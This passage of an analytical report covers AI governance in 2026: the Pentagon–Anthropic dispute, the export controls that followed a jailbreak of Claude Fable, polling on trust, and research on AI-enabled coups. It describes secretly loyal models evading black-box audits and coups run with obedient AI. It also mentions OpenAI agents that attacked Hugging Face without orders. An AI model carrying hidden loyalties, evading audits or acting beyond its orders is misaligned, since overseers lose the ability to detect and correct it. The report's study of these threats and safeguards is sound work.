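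Together, the rulings currently mean that the government can shut a supplier out of defence work for refusing its terms, but it cannot order the supplier's other customers to drop it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal did little to keep AI out of the disputed uses.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who would have the state take over failing AI companies, argue that neither side in the dispute represents the public. Amodei answers to his board and Hegseth to the president. Congress had not voted on either of Anthropic's limits. The phrase "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and Amodei complained that surveillance law is out of date. Congress could update the law for every supplier at once, whereas a limit in Anthropic's contract covers only Claude.

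Critics have also called Anthropic's supporters inconsistent, because many of those supporters want the state to control AI companies yet cheered when one defied the state. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, is among those who reject the charge, and there is good reason to. People can support speed limits and still object when a police chief impounds a critic's car. Similarly, they can support a law that applies to every developer and includes a right of appeal, but object to a penalty that a minister announces on social media before his staff have written up the findings. The charge does apply to anyone who would have welcomed the same penalty against a company they disliked.

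### Improvised control over new models

On 12 June 2026 the government used another power, export control, to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable is a version with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that gave Fable Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar tricks worked on other companies' public models.

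Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell Americans from foreigners. After two weeks of daily talks, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable became available to the public again, while Mythos stayed limited to approved organisations.

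The White House also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. During the Pentagon dispute, Altman had suggested that it might be better for the government to build AGI, but he was less comfortable with this more limited state control. He wrote that extensive testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

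These interventions had some advantages. The government responded quickly to a specific danger, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, and the order lasted only 18 days. Amodei's worry that the state is too slow to supervise AI now looks weaker. A legislature could not have done the same in the time available.

The process was still a poor model for supervision. Anthropic had no published standard to consult beforehand on how resistant to jailbreaks Fable had to be. The warning came from a company that rents chips to Anthropic and trains competing models, so the government needed a way to check the claim independently. An official who chooses which companies get a powerful model first can give them a large commercial advantage. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a framework "built on the fly" and reports that European officials were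 frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

The June orders are also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case. Lin thought officials were unlikely to collaborate on Mythos with a company they truly suspected of sabotage. The government could answer that a model may be useful for defending networks and still be unsuitable for a battlefield. That is a fair reply about the product, but it does little to support the claim that the government could not trust the company.

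Review of new models is still formally voluntary. An executive order issued before June had rejected mandatory licensing, according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*. Anthropic has since committed to work with the government on testing, standards and releases, and a later White House accord urged the whole industry to give outside evaluators access. Congress has not passed a licensing law, but companies now know that the government can use export controls to block a model, so they may find it hard to refuse a request. The public gets some of the protection of licensing without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include.

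### State laws

Several states have written clearer duties than the federal government. Their laws are aimed at large frontier developers:

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
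| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These duties make companies more open, but none requires a company to get a state's approval before releasing a model. Their effect depends on what companies write in their frameworks and what they notice in their own systems. Relying on incident reports is a problem because a company can report only the incidents it recognises. In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed its role quickly enough to meet even New York's deadline, but only after missing weeks of earlier warnings.

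Illinois's audits could help here, because an outsider might ask about an unexplained message board that busy employees had ignored. That will depend on whether auditors can examine models in internal testing and can risk upsetting the companies that pay them. The first audits are also more than a year away, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

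A federal law could replace some of these state rules, so it matters who writes it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill under discussion. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws.

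Critics of AI companies often warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is meant to supervise. This usually happens gradually, as officials come to depend on the industry for information and future jobs. A company that drafts the law can gain this influence sooner by limiting the regulator's powers.

Two parts of the draft fit that worry. If evaluators need no licence, a company has more freedom to pick a friendly one. If officials have to prove an imminent catastrophe in court, they will usually lose or act too late, because the evidence about a new model is uncertain and most of it belongs to the developer. The June order against Fable might well have failed that test.

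Other facts fit less well. The bill would have let the government block models, including Anthropic's. No federal AI law now gives it that power. Companies and campaign groups of every kind send draft bills to Congress. A company might also ask for a weak law because it thinks a stronger one cannot pass.

Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In his November principles, Amodei then went further than the draft, asking for licensed evaluators and a power to block models even without imminent danger. Public criticism probably contributed to that, although he had supported a government power to block models since June.

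The regulator does not exist yet, so the episode is better evidence of an attempt to shape regulation than of regulatory capture. Requiring companies to publish the bills they give to legislators could be a practical safeguard. If Politico had not obtained the draft, few people outside Congress could have compared it with what Amodei was saying in public.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

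A government can do great harm with much simpler AI. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told them why a particular family's application had scored highly.

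For years the tax authority made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Many owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed legislators and judges as well as officials. The government resigned in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data.

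The harsh repayment rules did more damage than the model, and officials would have ruined some families even without the model. It added to the harm by directing suspicion at foreigners and giving officials no reasons that a parent could dispute. Journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, but by then it had harmed tens of thousands of families. This kind of scrutiny is still an advantage of democratic government over most other custodians. The tax authority needed very little computing power, so limits on frontier compute would not have prevented the scandal.

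## Whom the public trusts with AI

Most Americans doubt that either AI companies or their own government will handle AI well. Surveys from 2026 measure that distrust fairly clearly, but they are much less informative about whom people would put in charge instead, because the answers depend heavily on the choices pollsters offer.

### Trust in company leaders

In November 2026, 33% of American adults had confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's best interests. Ludwig (2026), in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, reports that this was lower than for the other groups in the survey. The polling organisation behind it, Pew Research Center, has asked since 2016 how much confidence people have in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026) gives the answers of 5,111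 adults in October 2025:

| Group | A great deal or a fair amount of confidence |
|---|---|
| Scientists | 77% |
| The military | 76% |
| Police officers | 70% |
| Public school principals | 70% |
| Religious leaders | 56% |
| Journalists | 47% |
| Business leaders | 36% |
| Elected officials | 28% |

Tech leaders were not on the 2025 list, so any comparison with it is rough. Confidence in journalists fell to 43% by December 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans express low confidence in journalists* (2026), so a three-point gap between tech leaders and business leaders, measured a year apart, means little. The figures also don't show that Americans trust politicians more than tech executives. In 2025, 28% had confidence in elected officials, so either that share has since risen by more than five points or Pew left elected officials out of the November comparison.

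Pew asked about tech leaders in general, but in August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the research company Generation Lab asked about AI in particular. They asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine people in the industry to act responsibly on AI. Distrust ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* puts Dario Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai at about 75%, and Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk at about 70%. It also gives 75% for Sam Altman, but Financial Express gives about 70%. The lower figure is probably right, because TechSpot reports that Altman was the second most trusted of the nine.

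About 35% of respondents trusted Nadella and 65% did not. Those figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not answer "don't know", which matters most for the less famous executives. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that only 6% of American adults used Anthropic's Claude in February, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, and many of the young people who distrusted Amodei may have known little about him. The survey is good evidence that young Americans are suspicious of AI executives as a class, but poor evidence that they have compared Amodei with Musk and prefer Musk.

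Companies that only use AI are no more trusted. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

### Trust in governments

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults about their confidence in companies and the government. The table, from *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the share with little or no confidence in each. The party columns include people who only lean towards a party.

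| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democrat. Democrats' distrust of the government rose 20 points while Republicans' fell nine, so many people seem to have been judging whoever was in office. The next election could reverse the pattern.

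The public trusted the government less than the companies in 2026, but Pew asked about different tasks. Someone can expect Congress to regulate AI badly without thinking that officials would misuse AI more than executives would. Wording also matters. In an earlier survey, Pew asked about trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI, without the word "government", and only 47% had little or no trust, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

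People who doubt the government often still want it to act. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May, two-thirds thought that government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate uses of AI (CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026)). In a University of Pennsylvania survey reported the same month, nearly two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Weingarten's *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows* (2026)).

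Trust in AI regulators varies widely between countries. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports a survey of 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries, conducted between February and May. Across these countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35% trusted the United States and 34% the European Union. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to do so, compared with about four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru.

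In 2025 Pew had asked the same questions in 25 other countries, where people trusted the EU most and China least. That doesn't mean China has overtaken the others, because people in middle-income countries tend to view it more favourably anyway. Trust in people's own countries to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece in 2025, with an average of 55%, according to the Greek news site in.gr's *Δεν εμπιστεύονται το κράτος οι Έλληνες για τη ρύθμιση της AI* (2026).

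Much of this trust probably comes from people's general opinion of each power, since few respondents can have studied how China or the EU regulates AI. In Peru, 57% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI.

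### Who should set the rules

In the CNBC survey, 40% of young Americans wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and 8% wanted no regulation. But when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%).

The industry came first partly because Fox split government into three options, which together attracted 61%. Younger voters in that poll still leaned towards letting the industry supervise itself, but most young adults in the CNBC survey distrusted every executive on the list. Some may have changed their minds in the eight months between the polls, or they may distrust executives and still prefer them to politicians.

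Expert bodies do well in polls that include them as an option. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, asked American adults who should determine the course of advanced AI and reported that international scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies a very close second. Majorities in all 11 countries surveyed in spring 2024 wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain (Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026)). These results fit Americans' high confidence in scientists. But an "independent expert body" is easy to support when nobody has specified who would appoint or pay the experts.

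Campaign groups have polled the public on more specific policies, sometimes with wording that favours their side. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative it offered. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked whether states should be able to pass their own AI laws and found 57% in favour, 24% against and 18% unsure. The question linked state laws to "local needs and concerns" and a ban on them to the convenience of companies, which probably raised support for state laws. The lead is large enough that supporters might well have outnumbered opponents with neutral wording too.

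### Rules, ownership and compute

Support for a federal AI regulator is weak evidence that people want the government to own AI companies or their data centres, just as people who trust food inspectors don't necessarily want them to run restaurants.

In a survey of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund, as Bernie Sanders has proposed, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026). If this sample and the one behind Pew's February figure represent the same public, at least 36% of Americans support the transfer but have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. Some of them may care more about the money than about the votes that come with the shares. The 69% support for public ownership is therefore weaker evidence of support for public control than it may first appear.

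Pollsters have rarely asked who should control the computing power behind AI, and the closest questions are about data centres. In the CNBC survey, 60% wanted construction to slow down and 15% wanted it to speed up. Common Dreams (2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll in which more than 60% of Americans opposed AI facilities in their area. Local campaigners often object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and the small number of lasting jobs, and they would have the same complaints if a government or a research commons owned the building.

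Pew's question about the pace of AI is more relevant to proposals to limit compute. In February, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. This suggests that many people might support some kind of limit, but Pew did not ask what they would give up for one, or whether they would accept it if China refused to adopt one.

### Amodei's explanation

Amodei addressed the distrust in a post on X on 15 August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker accused him of feeding a public backlash with his warnings about AI. Amodei replied that his messages had covered risks and benefits about equally, and called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and suspect all of them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario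 Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). He traced the causes back decades and saw AI as only the latest case.

Older surveys support Amodei on the history. In late 2018, before chatbots were widely used, about half of Americans told Pew that tech leaders cared about people little or none of the time. But distrust that goes back decades can't easily explain a sudden change, and Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% between 2025 and 2026. Fear of losing jobs also grew over that year and may account for some of the rise, and company leaders' predictions of mass unemployment may have added to that fear. Baker could therefore be partly right about the recent backlash even if Amodei is right about the older distrust.

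Amodei thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the great benefits they promised. He did not expect advertising to help, but said "actually curing cancer" would. A cure would show that AI is useful, but people would learn much less from it about how AI's makers would behave if their interests and the public's diverged.

Amodei also argued that many people see regulation as a way to restrain companies, while Silicon Valley tends to equate it with regulatory capture. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, answered that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want. The surveys support Amodei's description of public opinion, since majorities want more regulation. They cannot test Sacks's claim, which is about how regulation turns out.

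TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* argues that people distrust AI because it "can't be trusted". It cites AI's growing use by the military, the police and intelligence agencies. On this view, the industry's problem is its conduct, which better communication would only hide.

### Being trusted, trustworthy and accountable

People trust a custodian if they expect it to behave well. The custodian is trustworthy if it would in fact behave well, and accountable if others can find out what it did and then punish, overrule or replace it. Most surveys measure only trust. Pew Research Center came closer to measuring trustworthiness and accountability in its late 2018 survey of 10,618 adults, which asked separately whether powerful groups care about people, give accurate information and own up to mistakes. Star Tribune's *Who do Americans trust?* quotes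 Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's technology research, as saying that Americans "don't have yes-no answers to trust". In the survey, 55% thought that tech leaders admit mistakes and take responsibility little or none of the time. These answers still record only what people believe about the leaders' conduct, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

There is a democratic case for giving public trust some weight, because the public has to live with what is done by whoever controls the computing power. If most people distrust those in control, they will meet resistance, as the builders of data centres already have. Widespread distrust is also a good reason to look for misconduct, and both companies and governments have committed plenty of it.

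But trust is a bad way to choose the custodian. The American military leads business leaders by 40 points in confidence ratings, so if ratings decided the matter, it would have a far better claim to the country's AI chips. Hardly anyone who has proposed a custodian would accept that result. Ratings also shift with the party in power, and leaders can raise theirs by being good at seeming trustworthy. Stewart and Tanner (2026) argue in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* that the industry will need guardrails, including protections for workers, intellectual property and the environment, to regain young people's trust. Putting guardrails first seems right, because binding rules give people a reason to trust a company regardless of its leader's character.

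Accountability is more useful than trust because voters can remove a government they were wrong to elect, but they can't remove the head of Anthropic or Meta. It makes more sense for the public to use elections and legislation to decide what any controller of computing power may do, and who can stop it, than to choose the controller by popularity.

Most of the people AI affects cannot vote in American elections, yet American courts and agencies have authority over most of the world's recent compute. In the median country of Pew's 2026 survey, only 35% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. No government in the surveyed countries can overrule an American decision about AI.

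## Could a small group with enough compute seize power?

Voters can remove a government only if soldiers, police and officials act on the result. Rulers, and anyone who wanted to overthrow them, have always depended on such people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could end this dependence by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They wrote the report for Forethought, the group that advised against a single Western AI project.

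### Why a coup needs followers

In a military coup, officers use force or the threat of it to replace a government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader gradually removes the checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them were in mature democracies.

A minority of the armed forces can carry out a successful coup. Davidson explained why in *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, drawing on a book by Naunihal Singh. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so most side with whoever seems to be winning, and plotters succeed by making the outcome look settled. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Soldiers' expectations of one another also protect stable democracies. American soldiers, for example, expect one another to obey the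 constitution, so a plotter has little hope of persuading them that a coup has already succeeded.

Plotters who seize power still need people to run the country. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through society.

AI could remove both obstacles, because a plotter would not have to persuade machines built to obey one person, and those machines could replace striking workers. Davidson thinks secret control of a tenth of a military's AI systems might be enough to seize power if the other nine tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers because staying neutral sounds like the safest behavior for an armed robot.

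The argument is about AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Most of the military routes to seizing power also require armed forces to deploy robots that can fully replace soldiers.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors, and each suits some leaders better than others.

A leader could openly demand AI systems that obey them personally. The danger comes mainly from heads of state and military commanders, whose authority gives them a respectable reason to ask. A president could insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the armed forces might deploy them before anyone had decided how the robots should respond to illegal orders. A company head could similarly replace engineers with AI that carries out any legal instruction. Employees whom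 AI could replace would lose the power OpenAI's staff used in 2023 when they threatened to leave.

Company heads are best placed to make AI systems secretly loyal, because they control how the systems are made. An executive could order the company's AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the one after. Eventually the armed forces might buy systems that secretly served someone outside the chain of command. Officials, senior employees and foreign spies could try the same, and officials would find it easier if the state ran AI development.

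Company, political and military leaders could each gain exclusive access to the strongest AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Davidson and colleagues expected them to restrict access to the most dangerous abilities further. Anthropic has since restricted access to Mythos, its hacking model. A chief executive could demand unrestricted access in the name of productivity, and a president or general could do so in the name of national security. They could then use AI to outmanoeuvre opponents, hack military systems or design weapons in secret.

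The risk factors also reinforce one another. An openly loyal AI workforce inside a company could create secret loyalties without any engineer finding out, and exclusive access to the best AI would make those loyalties harder for outsiders to detect.

AI companies are already replacing some of the people who might notice an attempt to seize power. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them.

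Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI escaping human control, and they found that senior staff still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. They present no evidence that anyone is preparing a coup. But Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions at Anthropic waiting for a person to respond, so any company racing its competitors has a strong commercial reason to remove more people from the process.

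### From chips to AI workers

Compute sets a limit on how many AI workers a leader can run. The number is the leader's stock of chips divided by the chips each worker needs. Here is a rough calculation for OpenAI's chips, with these assumptions:

- OpenAI has 1,743,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate for December 2025, and uses all of them to run AI workers.
- An H100 can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, or 8 × 10^14.
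- An AI worker can do any job a person can, and needs as many operations a second as a human brain. Davidson and colleagues use estimates for the brain that range from 10^13 to 10^17.
- The AI works all 8,760 hours of the year. An average American works about 1,800, so each AI worker does the work of nearly five people.

| Operations per second per worker | H100-equivalents per worker | AI workers running at once | Equivalent full-time people | The same, with a fifth of the chips |
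|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.0125 | 139 million | 680 million | 136 million |
| 10^15 | 1.25 | 1.4 million | 6.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 10^17 | 125 | 14,000 | 68,000 | 14,000 |

The calculation of how many workers OpenAI's chips could replace can't support a confident forecast, because its highest result is ten thousand times its lowest. The middle result is more than four times Amazon's workforce of 1.5 million, and the lowest is about half the Manhattan Project's workforce at its peak. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Davidson and colleagues assumed that the largest company would have 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030, enough for between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, and considered the upper end more plausible.

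If five holders shared OpenAI's chips equally, the total number of AI workers would stay the same, but each holder's workers would be outnumbered four to one by the others'. To outnumber the others combined, one holder would need to get more than four times as much work out of each chip as they do. With n equal holders, it would need more than n − 1 times as much.

How long a lead a group would need to outweigh its rivals depends on the pace of progress. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, the compute needed to train a model to a given level was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold advantage takes about 15 months. But Davidson gave a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully took over AI research. Three years at that rate is a 27-fold gain, so a four-month lead could outweigh as many as 26 equal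 rivals combined. This is only a rough guide because the threefold figure is for training models, and the compute needed to run them may fall at a different rate.

Splitting up the chips is therefore a good defence if progress stays steady, but it works poorly if progress suddenly accelerates. Compute also affects whether progress accelerates, since a holder with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. According to an analysis that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Anthropic's models have recently improved at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's own work on developing these models is probably one reason.

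A leader can also make a model more capable by giving it more compute for each answer. Doing this raised the score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. Whoever allocates a company's chips could therefore get much better advice than colleagues who use the same model.

### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

Auditors have had little success so far finding secret loyalties by questioning a model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built test models that favoured a particular politician in certain circumstances and otherwise behaved normally. Auditors who could only talk to the models could rarely tell them from ordinary ones. They did better when they knew whom the model served, but still missed most cases. Checking the training data worked better.

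*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The paper argues that a specific beneficiary gives defenders an advantage, because they can test how a model treats the people and governments most likely to have corrupted it. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that this advantage is small for auditors who can only ask the model questions. Auditors probably also need to see the training data and the model's internals, which companies are reluctant to show outsiders.

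*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same authors, says that even checking the data may fail, because data that looks harmless can sometimes pass on a hidden trait. It also distinguishes narrow loyalties from much broader ones. A model with a narrow loyalty does one particular thing when a particular trigger appears, while a model with a broad loyalty looks for opportunities in every situation and chooses its own methods.

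The coup argument mostly depends on broad loyalties, and it is still unclear whether anyone can build them with current methods. Lamerton and Roger's models were also far smaller than frontier models. Their study is good evidence that audits are weak, but it doesn't show that an executive could build an AI capable of planning a coup for years without being noticed.

Users soon noticed that Grok 4 tended to consult Elon Musk's posts, which looked a little like a secret loyalty to him, though apparently an unintended one.

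### Refusals, rivals and the power supply

Some obvious obstacles to an AI-enabled coup are stronger against company heads than against heads of state.

AI systems might refuse to help a small group seize power. Companies train their public models to decline many harmful requests, but they also keep research versions without these safeguards, and an executive could use one. Companies probably don't need to keep these versions, since they could make one for a particular safety test and delete it afterwards. Even a law-abiding model could help a plotter by mistake if the plotter gave it false information or found a legal loophole that it would accept.

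A plotter also needs AI that obeys reliably. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without orders, and someone who staged a coup with similar systems could easily lose control of them. That risk should deter a sensible plotter today, but the deterrent should weaken as companies get better at making AI obey.

A small group trying to seize power would face rivals that also had powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues expected rising costs, faster progress or government centralisation to reduce the number of frontier developers. That had not happened by the end of 2025, when five American developers each had more than 600,000 H100-equivalents. Competitors with similar models could examine a company's products, expose hidden loyalties and help the state defend itself. They would do less to stop a president whose robots already obeyed him, because even a company with equally good AI has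 no army.

The state, or the owner of the data centres a company rents, could also switch them off. This is a strong check on company heads, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips. A large data centre is hard to hide and needs electricity, staff and spare parts. But somebody has to notice the danger in time. If secretly loyal AI systems were already running on the military's own computers, switching off the company's data centres would not stop them. The check is also weaker against a head of state, who would command the police that might otherwise be sent to cut the power.

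A company head would probably also need a large technical lead to hide an AI's secret loyalty from auditors, hack many different military systems at once or build weapons faster than the government could respond. A president who could persuade the armed forces to buy robots that put his orders above the law would not need a technical lead. Concentrated compute therefore matters most for a coup by a company head, while the rules for military AI matter more than who owns the chips if a head of state attempts the coup.

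Power could also become concentrated without a coup, as Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, describes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. A company with a monopoly on AI labour might grow faster than everyone else until it was richer than the rest of the world combined, although no company today earns even 1% of the world's income. People might also come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favoured the companies that built them.

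Hadshar calls the economic routes quite speculative and gives several reasons why power might stay distributed. AI may be less capable than many people expect, or may speed up its own development only slightly. Voters, courts, the press and the many powerful people who would lose out may resist successfully if they can see what is happening. She still thinks extreme concentration of power is likely enough to rank among the world's most pressing problems, but doesn't claim it is the most likely outcome.

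### Would a human dictator prevent an AI takeover?

Many people who worry about powerful AI are more afraid that misaligned systems will seize power for themselves. When Davidson published a summary of the report online, he wrote that AI-enabled coups were about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. He thought a human takeover would deserve a lot of attention even if it were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover.

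One reader used this comparison to argue against him. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. If the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%, a dictator who ended the race to build AI, and with it that danger, would be a lesser evil than letting the race continue. On this reasoning, people who think the chance is higher than 10% should hesitate to prevent coups.

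The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the dictator would prevent an AI takeover. One participant replied that a coup leader would probably make a takeover easier. Most people would oppose the coup, so the leader could not use them to supervise the AI and would have to trust it with military power. If the AI then handed that power to the leader, it was probably well aligned already, and the coup would have prevented little. Another participant doubted that obedience would show the AI was aligned, since a misaligned AI might keep a human figurehead for as long as it was useful.

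The authors also replied that most of their safeguards work against both dangers. An audit for secret loyalties may uncover goals that nobody intended, and strict security makes it harder for a person or an AI to tamper with training. They accepted that some measures could reduce one risk while raising the other, and that people should judge each one separately. The most obvious candidate is sharing dangerous capabilities more widely.

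### Who would have to adopt the safeguards

Davidson and colleagues address most of their recommendations to AI companies and governments:

| Safeguard | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Write rules that make AI refuse to help with coups, insert secret loyalties or get round security, and put them in government contracts too | AI companies |
| Have several independent groups try to make models break those rules | AI companies and outside testers |
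| Check models, training data and code for secret loyalties | AI companies and auditors |
| Protect the training process from tampering, even by senior executives | AI companies |
| Disclose what models can do and how the company uses its compute | AI companies |
| Give several independent parties access to the strongest AI | AI companies |
| Make all these measures compulsory through purchasing terms, regulation and law | Governments |
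| Build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature | Governments |
| Forbid partisan use of government AI, buy military AI from several suppliers and let nobody direct enough of it to stage a coup | Governments and armed forces |
| Avoid a single central AI project unless other risks require one, and build in strong checks if it goes ahead | Governments |

Some of the detailed advice concerns compute. Within a company, projects that use a lot of compute should need approval from more people and closer review, because creating a well-hidden loyalty probably takes a lot of compute. No team or small group of executives should have much more compute for AI research, or much better models, than everyone else. These rules would be fairly easy for a company to adopt because it wouldn't have to give up any chips. But they would limit its leaders' freedom to move compute around,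 which those leaders may not welcome.

*AI Integrity* (2026) adds proposals for the American government, including new research programmes on detecting compromised models and a centre where AI developers and security agencies would share information about threats.

A leader who wanted to seize power would first try to remove the safeguards, but Davidson and colleagues argue that no single leader can remove all of them. For example, a company cannot abolish government oversight, and a government cannot easily rewrite limits that a supplier has built into its AI. They also think many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

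The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 suggests contract terms are weaker protection than hoped. When Anthropic insisted on its limits, the Pentagon excluded it and did business with OpenAI. Buying military AI from several suppliers prevents dependence on one company, but also lets a government more easily drop the supplier with the strictest rules. And if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, an official could argue that a model trained to refuse orders is a supply-chain risk. A law requiring every military AI system to refuse illegal orders would avoid both problems, since no supplier could win a contract by leaving the safeguard out.

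Safeguards can also backfire. Hadshar warns that closer government supervision of AI companies could make a coup by officials easier, and that talk of coups might give ambitious people ideas or lead them to move first. One reader of the report feared that politicians would respond to the danger by putting their allies in charge of AI companies.

Because of these risks, it matters who supervises. Davidson and colleagues propose that a company's board, many of its employees, auditors and legislators from several parties have the same access to strategic AI as the head of state and the company's executives. Where that is too dangerous, several of these groups would at least see the records of how leaders used the AI. A legislature with its own experts and access to AI could supervise companies without relying on the president, who might be planning a coup.

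## Does wider access to powerful AI create more danger than it removes?

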